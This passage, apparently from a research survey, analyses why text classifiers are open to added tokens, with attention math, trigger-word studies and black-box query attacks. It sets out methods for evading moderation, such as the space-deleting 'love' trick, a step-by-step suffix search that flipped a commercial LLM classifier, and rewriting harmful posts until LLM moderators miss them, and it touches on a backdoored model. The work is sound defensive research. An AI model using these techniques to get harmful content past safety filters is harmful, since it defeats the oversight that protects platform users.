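The average over the text is exactly what the layer would output without the prefix, if shifting the text by a few positions doesn't change its keys and values. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives this formula for learned prefixes that adapt a model to new tasks.

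If the classifier calculates its score directly from this output, the score is the same kind of mixture. Suppose the text alone scores 3 and the prefix alone scores −6. Together they score 3(1 − a) − 6a = 3 − 9a, where a is the prefix's weight in the mixture, so the decision flips once a exceeds one third, however long the text is.

Length still matters, because more text makes X larger and a smaller. Suppose every text token has a q · k of 0 and therefore adds 1 to X, while each of the three prefix tokens has a q · k of z. The prefix then gets a third of the attention when exp(z) is a sixth of the number of text tokens. The table compares this with the averaging classifier:

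| Tokens in the text | Averaging: contribution needed from each prefix token | Attention: q · k needed from each prefix token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −3.33 | 1.2 |
| 200 | −33.3 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | −333 | 5.8 |

When a text is ten times as long, an added token must contribute ten times as much to have the same effect in a classifier that averages its tokens. In an attention layer, the token's q · k needs to be only 2.3 (ln 10) higher, because attention weights grow exponentially with q · k. This makes long texts much easier to attack than they would be under averaging.

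A single token's influence still fades as the input gets longer, because keys and queries have a limited size. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves that replacing any one token except the last changes a transformer's final vector by at most a constant divided by the length of the input. The constant depends on the weights and can be very large. For example, a token with a q · k of 6 receives as much attention as 403 tokens with a q · k of 0. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM don't have this limit, so a single token can noticeably change their final state even when the text is very long.

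### What more layers add

In a single layer, a prefix can't change how much attention the text's tokens get relative to one another. If "superb" gets twice as much attention as "dull" without a prefix, it still gets twice as much with one, because the prefix shrinks both weights by the same factor. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) proves this and then works out what happens in the next layer.

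The first layer mixes some of the prefix's contribution into the vector of every text token that can attend to the prefix. When the second layer compares two of these vectors, the result is the original comparison, scaled down, plus three new terms. The first is the prefix's contribution compared with itself, the second depends only on the attending token, and the third depends only on the attended token. The third term can change how the attended tokens rank, so a prefix can make the second layer attend more to "dull" and less to "superb". In a deep classifier, a prefix can therefore flip the decision by changing which words of the review count, even if the prefix itself receives little attention in the last layer.

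Many language models also let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which gives the start of the input more influence. Suppose three prefix tokens precede 200 text tokens and every token divides its attention equally among those it can attend to. After one layer, the prefix makes up 1.5% of the last token's vector. This rises to 7.5% after two layers and 20% after three, because the last token also attends to text tokens that already contain some of the prefix.

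*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) describes the same effect in terms of paths: more paths lead to the last token's final vector from an early token than from a late one. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that attention alone makes this bias toward early tokens grow with depth, whatever the tokens mean, until the first token determines nearly everything.

Real models don't go that far, partly because residual connections carry each token's vector from layer to layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes these connections and the information the network receives about each token's position. It predicts that influence is often highest at both ends of the input and lowest in the middle. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, its predictions closely matched the measured influence of each token, with about 85% less error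 than two simpler versions of the theory.

*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the first few tokens also tend to draw unusually high attention whatever they are, a pattern called an attention sink. This helps an attacker only if the tokens also push the score in the direction the attacker wants. In the one-layer formula, the score changes by *a*, the prefix's share of the attention, times the difference between the prefix's score and the text's. A prefix that draws half the attention but has the same score as the text therefore changes nothing.

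### Prefix or suffix

In a model that reads from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A prefix can therefore alter the vector of every text token in every layer. A suffix leaves those vectors unchanged and affects only its own vectors and those of any later tokens, including the vector the classifier uses to compute the score.

A suffix has the different advantage that its vectors depend on the text before it, so the same suffix can act differently on different texts. The proofs of Petrov and colleagues rely on a prefix having the same vectors in front of every text. They don't cover ordinary tokens placed after the text, and they leave open whether suffixes can do more than prefixes.

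An added token's effect also depends on how the classifier computes its score from the final vectors. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) derives upper limits on how strongly each input token can affect the output of a left-to-right model. The limit depends on the paths from that token to the last position if the model uses only the last token's vector, and on the paths to every position if it averages all the final vectors. A prefix token has paths to every position, while the last suffix token reaches only its own, so averaging should favour prefixes. These are limits, not measured effects, but they suggest that results for suffixes may not carry over to prefixes.

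An experiment by Howe and colleagues supports this. They trained Pythia models of many sizes to recognise spam despite adversarial suffixes, then moved the adversarial tokens elsewhere in the text. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the tokens came 90% of the way through, but no model of any size resisted reliably when the tokens came first. They ran the prefix test only once per model because it took a lot of computation. Each new prefix changes all of the text's vectors, whereas an attacker testing suffixes can calculate those vectors once and reuse them.

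In a model that reads in both directions, prefixes and suffixes can both affect every position, but their placement can still matter. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) tested monoT5, a search ranker whose first stage reads in both directions. In one version of the ranker, putting "relevant:" five times in front of a document raised its rank by an average of 64 places out of 1,000, and 78% of documents moved up. Tokens at the end generally lowered the rank, with some exceptions in the smallest version. In the largest version, "relevant:" did little or slightly lowered the rank. Reading order can't explain the difference between placements, but the ranker may have learned it from where such words appeared in its training data.

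### Tracing attacks through attention

The closest evidence from real classifiers comes from swapping tokens rather than adding them. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that read text in both directions, to detect toxic comments. Each model has 144 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel within the layers. They attacked the models by swapping tokens, collected the texts on which the attack succeeded, and switched off one head at a time to see which of those texts the model then classified correctly.

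On Wikipedia comments, switching off a single attention head corrected about 70% of the errors in RoBERTa and 51% in BERT. On machine-written statements about minority groups, switching off one head corrected at most about 24% of the errors in either model.

The Wikipedia figures probably overstate how much of the attack depends on one head. The same heads mattered most for unaltered comments, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe them as toxicity detectors. They attacked 6,817 harmless comments and only 583 toxic ones, so at least three quarters of the 2,415 successful attacks on RoBERTa made a harmless comment look toxic. Removing a toxicity detector would correct many of these however the attack worked. About half of the machine-written statements were toxic, so the 24% is a better guide.

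*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) traces the effect of an added token, though in a language model with a planted backdoor. In one text, the model attended strongly to "dont" when the trigger was absent, and to the trigger itself and "ill" when it was present. The trigger thus drew attention and changed which other words received it, as the two-layer calculation allows. Training had planted this association, so it may be much stronger than any that a search would find in a normal classifier.

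### The same operation put to good use

Engineers also use prefixes to improve models. They freeze a model's weights and search for a prefix that, when added to every input, makes the model perform a chosen task. One precedent is adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker adds a learned pattern to a network's inputs so that it performs a task it wasn't trained for. A 2021 method for language models is called Word-level Adversarial ReProgramming.

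The methods differ in what they let the search choose:

| Method | What the search chooses |
|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | Real tokens |
| Prompt tuning | Vectors that replace token embeddings, whether or not any token has them |
| Prefix tuning | Vectors at every layer |

AutoPrompt uses gradients to swap tokens in a prompt so that the model gets better at tasks such as recalling facts or judging sentiment. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes greedy coordinate gradient, a leading attack algorithm, as an extension of AutoPrompt.

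Attackers who can submit only text have the weakest of these three options. In the *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) experiments, learning vectors only at the embedding layer worked significantly worse than learning them at every layer. Placing learned vectors between the input and the output also worked worse than placing them first. Performance improved with more vectors, up to 200 for summarising and 10 for turning tables into text, and then fell slightly.

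In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor results of prefix tuning on recent language models to the mixture formula, under which a short prefix has little effect on a long input and a long prefix outweighs the input. They compared the internal vectors of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a learned prefix, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. Similarity fell from 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors to 0.80 with 64. An attacker wants the prefix to outweigh the input, even though this is a fault when adapting a model.

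### What a prefix can't do

Petrov and colleagues showed the practical effect of their one-layer result with a tiny transformer trained to sort digits in ascending order. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. With a learned prefix instead, its accuracy was 0%, because the model still attended to the smallest digits first.

They then trained another small model on four tasks without telling it which one to perform, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. Adding a single learned vector before the input made it perform the chosen task with at least 90% accuracy. The prefix pushed the internal vectors for different inputs into one cluster per task, which seemed to switch the model to that task. With a prefix, a deeper model could also combine two tasks it had learned, sorting digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But it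 reached only 1% on a new counting task, while a similar model reached 92% after an equally small change to its weights.

These limits do little to protect a classifier. A universal prefix only has to make the classifier give one of its existing labels regardless of the text, which requires no new abilities. In a single layer, a one-token prefix adds only a constant push in one direction, but that can be enough.

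The experiments used toy models, and the one-layer limits don't fully carry over to deep models. Wang and colleagues found that a learned prefix substantially changed attention among the text tokens in the last layer of Llama 2, although their attention maps cover only one example from each of two datasets. This finding agrees with the two-layer calculation, but Wang and colleagues dispute that fixed attention patterns explain why prefix tuning does badly on large models.

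A prefix can do far more if it can contain any vectors, not just the embeddings of real tokens. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that even one attention layer with random weights can approximate a very broad class of continuous functions, given the right vectors before its input. The vectors act as a table of sample values, and attention interpolates between them. Better approximations need longer prompts, larger vectors or a wider network. An attacker limited to real tokens can't build such a table at will.

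Petrov and colleagues show by counting how much that restriction matters. If a model has V tokens in its vocabulary, reads one token and answers with one, there are V^V ways to assign an answer to each input. A one-token prefix can select at most V of them, but in a suitably built transformer, a single unrestricted vector can select any of them. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, also conclude that only changing the weights can overcome some limits of prompting. They treat a prompt as evidence about which training task the model has been given, so no prompt can select a task too different from all the training tasks.

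### Reaching a chosen output

Bhargava and colleagues measured how often a short prefix of real tokens can force a particular next token. They took Wikipedia excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of each, using Falcon models with 7 and 40 billion parameters and a Llama model with 7 billion. The results were:

| Target token | Share of cases in which the search succeeded |
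|---|---|
| The token that actually came next | At least 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | At least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the likelihood ranking (Falcon 7B) | 46% |

In the last test, the number of prefix tokens needed barely depended on how unlikely the target token was initially. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four or fewer added tokens, so a low initial probability is poor protection against a prefix. The true success rates may be higher than measured, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prefix exists.

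Flipping a classifier should usually be easier than this, because the attacker only needs one label to score higher than another, as when a language-model judge answers "yes" or "no". But Bhargava and colleagues made their own task easier by using very short texts, which do little to dilute the prefix's effect, and by searching for a new prefix for each one. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well prefixes work when they must be universal or when the documents are long.

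They also used the mixture formula to prove a limit for one attention layer. To reach a target output, the prefix has to cancel any part of the text's own output perpendicular to the target. The text's output has weight 1 − a and the prefix's has weight a, so the prefix can cancel a perpendicular part at most a/(1 − a) = P/X times as long as the prefix's longest value vector. If the perpendicular part is longer, the prefix can't produce the target. The limit rises in proportion to the number of prefix tokens and falls as the text gets longer. This limit is a weak defence, because an attacker only has to cross a threshold and doesn't need to produce an exact vector.

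Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, studied prompts made of real tokens in full transformers. They proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, even for a single text, but an attacker needs only one that works. They also proved that, for two texts with the same length and the same last token, the difference between the model's outputs shrinks as the prompt grows. It shrinks roughly in proportion to the text's length divided by the prompt's, so a long enough prompt makes the text almost irrelevant.

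Yu and colleagues also calculated how many sample texts it takes to be confident that a prompt will work on new ones. Suppose an attacker tunes a prompt of L tokens from a vocabulary of V on N texts. With probability 1 − δ, its success rates on those texts and on new ones from the same source differ by at most

(√(8L ln(V + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N.

For a three-token prefix and a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula gives about 30,000 reviews as the sample needed to keep the flip rates on the sample and on new reviews within ten percentage points of each other, with 95% probability. This is an overestimate. A standard argument that counts the 125 trillion possible prefixes, and allows for some doing well on the sample by chance, gives about 1,800. With 1,800 reviews, an attacker whose prefix flips 80% of the sample can expect it to flip at least 70% of new reviews from the same source.

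## Why text classifiers are especially open to added tokens

The usual explanations for why text classifiers are especially open to added tokens concern text itself. Text has no fixed length, there are a huge number of tokens to choose from, and training collections contain words that reveal the label. Text classifiers also have to score nonsense, they split unusual strings into unusual tokens, and they often score text that nobody reads. Some of these explanations are much better supported than others, and several also apply to images. Attention alone can't explain the difference, because image networks use it too.

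### A text can always get longer

Adding tokens to a text makes it longer and leaves all its original words in place. An image classifier, by contrast, takes a fixed number of pixels, so a sticker placed in a scene hides whatever is behind it. Putting the picture in a larger frame also loses detail, because the classifier shrinks the result to its usual size.

For some tasks, added words also can't make the original label wrong. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, pointed out that adding a hateful sentence to a friendly post makes it hateful, but adding a friendly sentence to a hateful post doesn't make it friendly. The correct label depends on whether the post contains any hateful material, while a classifier responds to how much of the text looks hateful. Similarly, a message that advertises pills is still spam however much small talk surrounds the advertisement.

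Because text length is unlimited, an attacker can also add many weak words instead of a few strong ones. In the earlier averaging example with a 20-token text, three added words each had to contribute less than −3.33. With thirty added words, each needs to contribute only slightly less than −0.33, which ordinary words may well do.

Replacing words is much more likely to change a text's meaning than adding them. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025) cites a 2023 token-level attack whose developers found that 56.5% of its edits changed the sentence's meaning. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) describes an attack on language models' written reasoning about maths problems. To preserve the meaning, the attack inserts tokens and leaves the original words alone. Insertion can still cause misreadings. In a problem about balloons, one model mistook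 the stray fragment "amps-bal" for a person who owned two balloons.

The argument from length is weaker for sentiment and inference tasks because added words can change the correct label, so the attacker has to find words that leave it unchanged.

### The "love" attack

Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers. In one attack, they added 10 to 50 random words to the end of each hateful text, a large addition to a tweet of about 20 words. They drew the words either from the 1,000 most common words in English books or from the harmless texts in the classifier's training data. The table gives the F1 measure for hateful texts, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful texts the classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are hateful.

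| Classifier and training texts | No attack | Common words added | Words from harmless texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Small neural network on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network, hateful against all other tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Same network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
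| Same network, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Logistic regression on words, three classes of tweets | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Adding common words made six of the seven classifiers perform worse, although nobody had searched for the most effective words. The exception helps explain why. It classified tweets as hateful, offensive or neither, and most of its training tweets were offensive. Common words don't suggest offensive speech, so adding them was unlikely to move a hateful tweet into the offensive class. Retraining on examples with added words restored most of the other classifiers to nearly their original performance.

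The attack in the paper's title adds the word "love" and deletes every space in the text. For a classifier that processes whole words, the input becomes one long unknown word followed by "love". The scores of all five word-based classifiers fell to 0.01 or less, and those of the two character-based ones fell to 0.52 and 0.55. Deleting the spaces caused nearly all of the drop, since that alone reduced the word-based classifiers' scores to 0.01 or less and the other two to 0.54 and 0.56.

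Gröndahl and colleagues also tried the combination on Perspective, a Google service that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The scores of nine insulting sentences fell from between 0.88 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.37, below Perspective's 0.40 threshold for text unlikely to be toxic. The researchers didn't test the two changes separately on Perspective, so "love" may have mattered more there.

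A single added word can also raise Perspective's score. Inserting a swear word into "You are great" raised it from 0.03 to 0.82, a shift of about 5 in log-odds if the score is a probability. *How toxic is antisemitism?*, a 2023 study of German posts on Telegram and Twitter, found that adding a mention of Jews or Israel to the end of a post raised its score whatever the post said about them. The effect was largest in short posts, as expected if longer texts dilute an added word.

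### Hate-speech classifiers since 2018

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) later supported the point about prevalence by mixing toxic text with varying amounts of harmless text and mapping the resulting embeddings. The embeddings are among those of toxic texts when a mixture has few harmless words, and among those of harmless texts when it has many.

Most of the newer figures, however, come from attacks that alter the hateful words themselves. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) reports that its best alteration got 86.8% of hateful texts past detection, but it treats surveys from 2018 as recent, so its experiments probably date from about that time. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's newer moderation model on hateful messages written by language models. On average, attacks succeeded about five percentage points less often than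 against its predecessor. The weakest attack, which introduces typos, still succeeded on 71% of the messages from an earlier study and 67% of a fresh sample. From a small number of messages checked by hand, the researchers estimate that about 80% of its successes were still as hateful as the originals. By that estimate, a little over half of the fresh messages were both hateful and undetected.

The difference between the two samples shows how much a result can depend on margins. The earlier study used a lower threshold to select the messages than to judge the attacks on them, so its moderation model passed 6 of the 120 messages before they were altered.

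Language models that act as moderators do no better against persistent rewriting. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had one language model rewrite Chinese posts over twelve rounds in response to a moderator's verdicts. On average across seven leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 80.3% of the rewritten posts got through with their harmful meaning still recognisable to another model. The rate for ordinary harmful posts may be lower, because the experiment started from 5,002 posts that had already slipped past a platform's filters. These newer attacks show that hate-speech classifiers remain easy to fool, but they provide little evidence about padding because none of them isolates the effect of added words.

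### Many choices and large jumps

Images give an attacker far more choice than the 125 trillion possible three-token prefixes, so the number of prefixes is not a decisive advantage. If an attacker may change each of the 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture by up to two brightness steps in either direction, the number of possible pictures has more than 105,000 digits.

The number of choices that work matters more. Song and colleagues found damaging prefixes among only 256 random three-word sequences, so prefixes with a large effect can't be very rare. Even if only one prefix in a million worked, there would be 125 million that did. The size of the vocabulary therefore makes an effective prefix likely to exist and makes blocking known prefixes one by one hopeless, but it doesn't make text more exposed than images.

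Text attacks change the input in larger steps than image attacks do. An image attack typically moves each pixel by at most 3% of its range, while swapping a token replaces every number in an embedding at once. One token can therefore change the score a great deal, but the attacker can't finely adjust the change.

Small steps can also do damage. Jiang and colleagues also shifted the embeddings of a question by between 0.5% and 3% of their range, too little to turn any token into another. On one set of single-step maths problems, Qwen 2.5 then gave a correct answer with sound reasoning on only 1.9% of the problems it had previously solved, compared with 88.3% for Mistral. Across three sets of problems, these shifts did more damage than inserted tokens to three of the five models and less to the other two. Someone who can submit only text can't make such shifts because text comes in whole tokens,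 which protects some models from the inputs that would damage them most.

The protection comes from limits on what the attacker can submit, so a model that only uses tokens internally doesn't have it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) tests an image model that first converts a picture into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Changing each pixel by up to 4/255 reduced the model's average accuracy on four test sets from 77.3% to 0.6%. The attacker could still change the pixels gradually, and those changes altered the tokens.

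### Words that give the label away

Dataset artefacts have the most direct evidence behind them, at least for natural language inference. After finding their triggers, Wallace and colleagues checked whether the same words already predicted the label in the training data. They ranked every word in the hypotheses by its pointwise mutual information with each label,

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))],

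which is zero when the word and the label occur together only as often as chance would produce.

Suppose the three labels are equally common and a word occurs in 300 hypotheses, 270 of them contradictions. The share of contradictions is 0.9 among hypotheses with the word and one third overall. The ratio of these shares is 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1. A word that occurs only three times, always in contradictions, would get a slightly higher value on almost no evidence. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every count, which lowers the common word's value to about 0.6 and the rare word's to 0.02.

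All ten trigger words that pushed pairs towards "contradiction" ranked above the 97th percentile for that label. "Nobody" ranked first, and the others included "sleeping", "cats" and "aliens". Eight of the ten triggers for "neutral" ranked above the 98th percentile, including "winning", "vacation" and "joyously". Only five of the ten triggers for "entailment" ranked above the 95th percentile, and "conspicuous" ranked at the 22nd.

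Triggers meant to produce an entailment prediction also worked badly, so the attack was strongest where the associations were strongest. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment mainly from how many words the hypothesis shares with the premise. A fixed trigger can't add the right shared words to every pair.

A ranking alone doesn't show whether the associations cause the errors. To test this, Wallace and colleagues picked the words with the highest association and added them to entailed hypotheses without any search. One model's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The results for "tv" and "naked" are better evidence, since "no" can be read as a denial. The model had seen "tv" mostly in contradictions and predicted a contradiction when it was added, though the word wouldn't lead a reader to that conclusion.

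The same explanation failed for reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. The attacker plants a false answer, such as "new york", in the paragraph and surrounds it with trigger words. Wallace and colleagues measured which words usually occur within four tokens of the answer to each type of question. Some trigger words fitted the pattern, such as "because", the word most strongly associated with answers to "why" questions, but others never appeared near such answers.

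They then built 20 triggers for each question type from the most strongly associated words and kept the best. The table gives the share of questions to which the model returned exactly the planted answer:

| Question | Planted answer alone | With strongly associated words | With words found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
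| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

The associated words helped much only for "who" questions. The models seem to have learned a broader shortcut of choosing a phrase of the right type in familiar surroundings. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the model chose the planted answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". The order of the surrounding words also mattered. In a second set of triggers, shuffling these words lowered success on "why" questions from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%, but on "where" questions only from 42.9% to 34.8%.

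Artefacts probably matter in hate-speech detection as well. Gröndahl and colleagues found that a network with an F1 of 0.83 on tweets similar to its training data reached only 0.14 on Wikipedia comments. Part of the drop reflects different definitions of hateful speech, but a classifier that had learned the general meaning of an insult should have done better. Image networks also rely on patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. But in text, the pattern can be a single word that an attacker can find in a frequency table and type.

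### Nonsense still gets a score

A standard classifier can't label a text as meaningless. It divides all of its probability among the labels it knows, and ordinary training includes no examples that would teach it to be unsure about gibberish. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) reports that BERT-family models still chose ordinary labels with high confidence after researchers destroyed the meaning of sentences, for instance by scrambling the words. Models trained only on scrambled sentences did nearly as well on the task as the best normally trained ones, so good results don't require much sensitivity to word order. Little in its training pushes such a classifier to treat "zoning tapping fiennes" differently from a grammatical phrase.

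A classifier's score can be arbitrary. Gröndahl and colleagues found that one of their classifiers reacted mostly to words it had never seen. Its vocabulary was so small that over 40% of the words in an average tweet became the same "unknown" token, which it had learned to associate with harmless text. This made it seem unusually good at telling offensive tweets from hateful ones, because it labelled 89% of the offensive ones as not hateful.

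Training on nonsense text seems to help, as it did for Lowd and Meek's spam filters, which had learned to treat random words as a sign of spam. But fluent prefixes such as "combined energy efficiency" also change scores, so a classifier that rejected all gibberish would still be vulnerable to them.

### Odd splits

Many tokenisers split rarer words into pieces, which a person reading the text doesn't see. In examples from *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), "Ostriches" becomes "O", "str", "ich" and "es" under one tokeniser, and "bury" becomes "b" and "ury". Across several tasks, language models generally did better on texts in which no word was split. In one case, replacing "bury" with "hide" corrected a wrong prediction. Rare words are also harder for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't prove that the splits cause the errors.

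A small edit can change how a text is split into tokens much more than it changes the text itself. Gröndahl and colleagues inserted a space into each content word, which a reader can easily undo. This reduced the F1 of one word-based network from 0.69 to 0.08 and had no effect on the two character-based classifiers. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) proposes randomly varying the splits so that a model depends less on any one of them.

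This weakness matters more for edits inside a text than for prefixes. The sentiment and inference classifiers that Wallace and colleagues attacked mostly took whole words as input, so the triggers can't have depended on odd word splits. Xu and colleagues also found that word fragments in a prefix are sometimes noticed.

### Scores that nobody checks

A meaningless prefix is more useful to an attacker when no one reads the text before its score is used. Jian and colleagues note that large platforms rely on automatic moderation because manual review can't keep up with the volume of posts. In some other uses, no one reads the text at all. For example, Becker and colleagues point out that OpenAI used its own moderation service to clean data while developing GPT-4.

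An attacker has less freedom with a public post than with a text that only feeds a ranking or a training set. The post may appear without review, but the attacker wants people to read it, and some of them will report it. The posts that Jian and colleagues collected came to light through such reports. This explanation concerns how organisations use classifiers, and it applies to images too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention that developers use CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, to filter image collections and detect explicit pictures.

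### What makes text harder to attack

Attacking a text classifier also poses problems that attacking an image classifier doesn't. Attackers have to test whole tokens one at a time, and the prefixes they find usually look out of place, as Song and colleagues' readers noticed. An image attacker can often make changes that people can't see.

It is hard to preserve a message's meaning when an attack does more than add words. When Becker and colleagues had a language model paraphrase hateful messages to get them past Perspective, 5 of the 10 successes they checked no longer targeted the same group, and 4 were no longer hateful. A classifier that passes such a message may be right. One of the word-replacement attacks they tested has a stricter version that doesn't change the names of groups. The newer moderation model resisted the stricter version noticeably better than its predecessor, but did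 slightly worse against the unrestricted one. The older comparison of attacks may therefore have counted some correct decisions as failures.

Adding random tokens usually does little on any one attempt. The random suffixes in He et al. succeeded so often because up to 500 were tried on each review. If every review were equally easy to flip, even the lowest success rate among the models would require only one suffix in 380 to work.

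The position of the random tokens matters. Jiang and colleagues scattered them through maths problems, adding about one token for every five in the question. Llama 3 then gave a correct answer with sound reasoning on only 49% of the problems it had solved before. A ten-token prefix before an intact text should be less disruptive, because it doesn't break up any phrases. Gröndahl and colleagues' random words worked for a different reason. They were common words, and there were enough of them to outnumber those in the original text.

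### Text and images side by side

CLIP has one network for images and one for text, which allows an unusually direct comparison of attacks on the two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked both networks in three versions of the model. Changing each pixel by at most 2/255 reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 76–78% to 0.0% in all three versions. Changing, adding or removing a single character reduced accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 67–74% to 36–45%.

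The image and text results are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty, even though the text side looks sturdier. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a small change can move a picture into one of many others, while the news articles have only four. There is also no way to equate changing one character with changing brightness by two steps. In the version that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested further, changing four characters brought accuracy on news close to zero. They didn't test added or replaced tokens, because such changes often alter the meaning.

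A cruder comparison, in *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), also makes text classifiers look harder to fool than image classifiers, but mostly because more effort went into the image attack. Hummel and colleagues used a 20-step gradient attack to reduce a digit classifier's accuracy from 98.63% to 0.41%. For text, they did no search and simply altered a few spam messages with digits in place of letters, extra spaces and a closing phrase such as "Thanks for your time". None of the messages they displayed changed from spam to legitimate, and the altered spelling caused the classifier to detect one it had previously missed. They describe the text experiment as a test of mild changes, not a full attack.

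Text classifiers are especially open to added tokens because an attacker can leave the original text intact and, once someone has found the right words, only has to type them. In tasks such as spam and hate-speech detection, the correct label also stays the same almost by definition. The comparisons above don't show that text classifiers are more fragile than image classifiers in general. An attacker who can compute an undefended image classifier's gradients can make it misclassify almost every image with pixel changes too small to see.

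## Attacks without access to the model

Most of the prefixes described so far came from searches that used the model's gradients, which only someone with its weights can compute. Companies rarely publish the weights of the classifiers they sell. An outsider can still submit texts to the classifier and use its outputs to search for a prefix, or find a prefix on another model and try it on the classifier. The first method has worked against a commercial classifier released this year. The second often works, but its success is hard to predict.

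### What a score gives away

Suppose a flagged text scores 3, the threshold is 0, and the attacker has 1,000 candidate words. Twenty of them each lower the score by 0.7, and the rest have no effect. The effects add up, so any five of the 20 flip the decision. An attacker who sees scores can find all 20 in 1,000 queries by testing each word alone. The same tests don't help an attacker who sees only labels, because no single word changes the label, and a random set of five words would work about once in 530 million tries.

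Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, tested how far scores alone can take an attacker. Their target was Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a text, such as whether a news story is about sports. It returns a probability for each possible answer in about 0.3 seconds. Their search exploits that speed:

1. Put a short starting phrase after the text.
2. Make 64 variants by randomly inserting, deleting, replacing and swapping words, mostly from a list of about 110.
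3. Submit every variant and keep the 16 best, judged mainly by the probability of the wrong answer.
4. Repeat until a variant flips the answer, then confirm it with three more queries, because Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests.
5. Delete words for as long as the answer stays wrong.

The suffix can have at most 32 tokens and can't include words that name the subject of the question, so it shouldn't change the correct answer.

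With up to 2,000 queries per text, the search flipped 58 (32%) of 180 correct and confident answers across nine datasets. The successful searches took a median of 1,380 queries. A higher limit would probably have flipped more answers, since searches were still succeeding when they reached 2,000 queries. For an email, 2,000 queries took about two minutes and cost about ten cents.

Liu and colleagues also searched for one universal suffix per dataset, using ten documents for each search. These suffixes flipped 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. The universal suffixes beat the tailored ones, but the search for them could use more queries. It could test 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, for up to 50,000 queries.

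Attacks that didn't use Jev's answers failed. In 10,240 tests, common prompt injections changed no correct decision, even when they included a forged copy of Jev's output. The injections include a request for a particular label and the successful suffixes don't, so these tests don't isolate the effect of feedback. The starting phrase is a better comparison. It had done best in earlier searches on emails, but it flipped no documents in the nine datasets until the search modified it. The finished suffixes also depended on their exact wording. Every altered version that Liu and colleagues tried flipped at most 4% of the unseen documents, so the suffixes behave more like adversarial suffixes than like instructions.

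### Working back from a wrong label

An attacker who sees only labels can start from a text that is already on the wrong side of the threshold or, like Lowd and Meek's spammer, from one so close to the threshold that one word can flip the label.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, compared the two kinds of feedback in attacks that replace words with synonyms. TextFooler, an established score-based attack, first measures how much each word affects the score and then replaces the most influential ones. Label-only attacks replace random words until the label flips. They then restore original words and try other synonyms, keeping only versions that still get the wrong label. The table gives results for BERT on film reviews, with the new label-only method, LBA:

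| Reviews and queries allowed | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: words changed | LBA: success | LBA: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 50 queries | 14% | 11% | 91% | 14% |
| Short, 150 queries | 73% | 15% | 95% | 12% |
| Long, 400 queries | 40% | 3% | 87% | 4% |
| Long, 1,000 queries | 75% | 5% | 93% | 4% |

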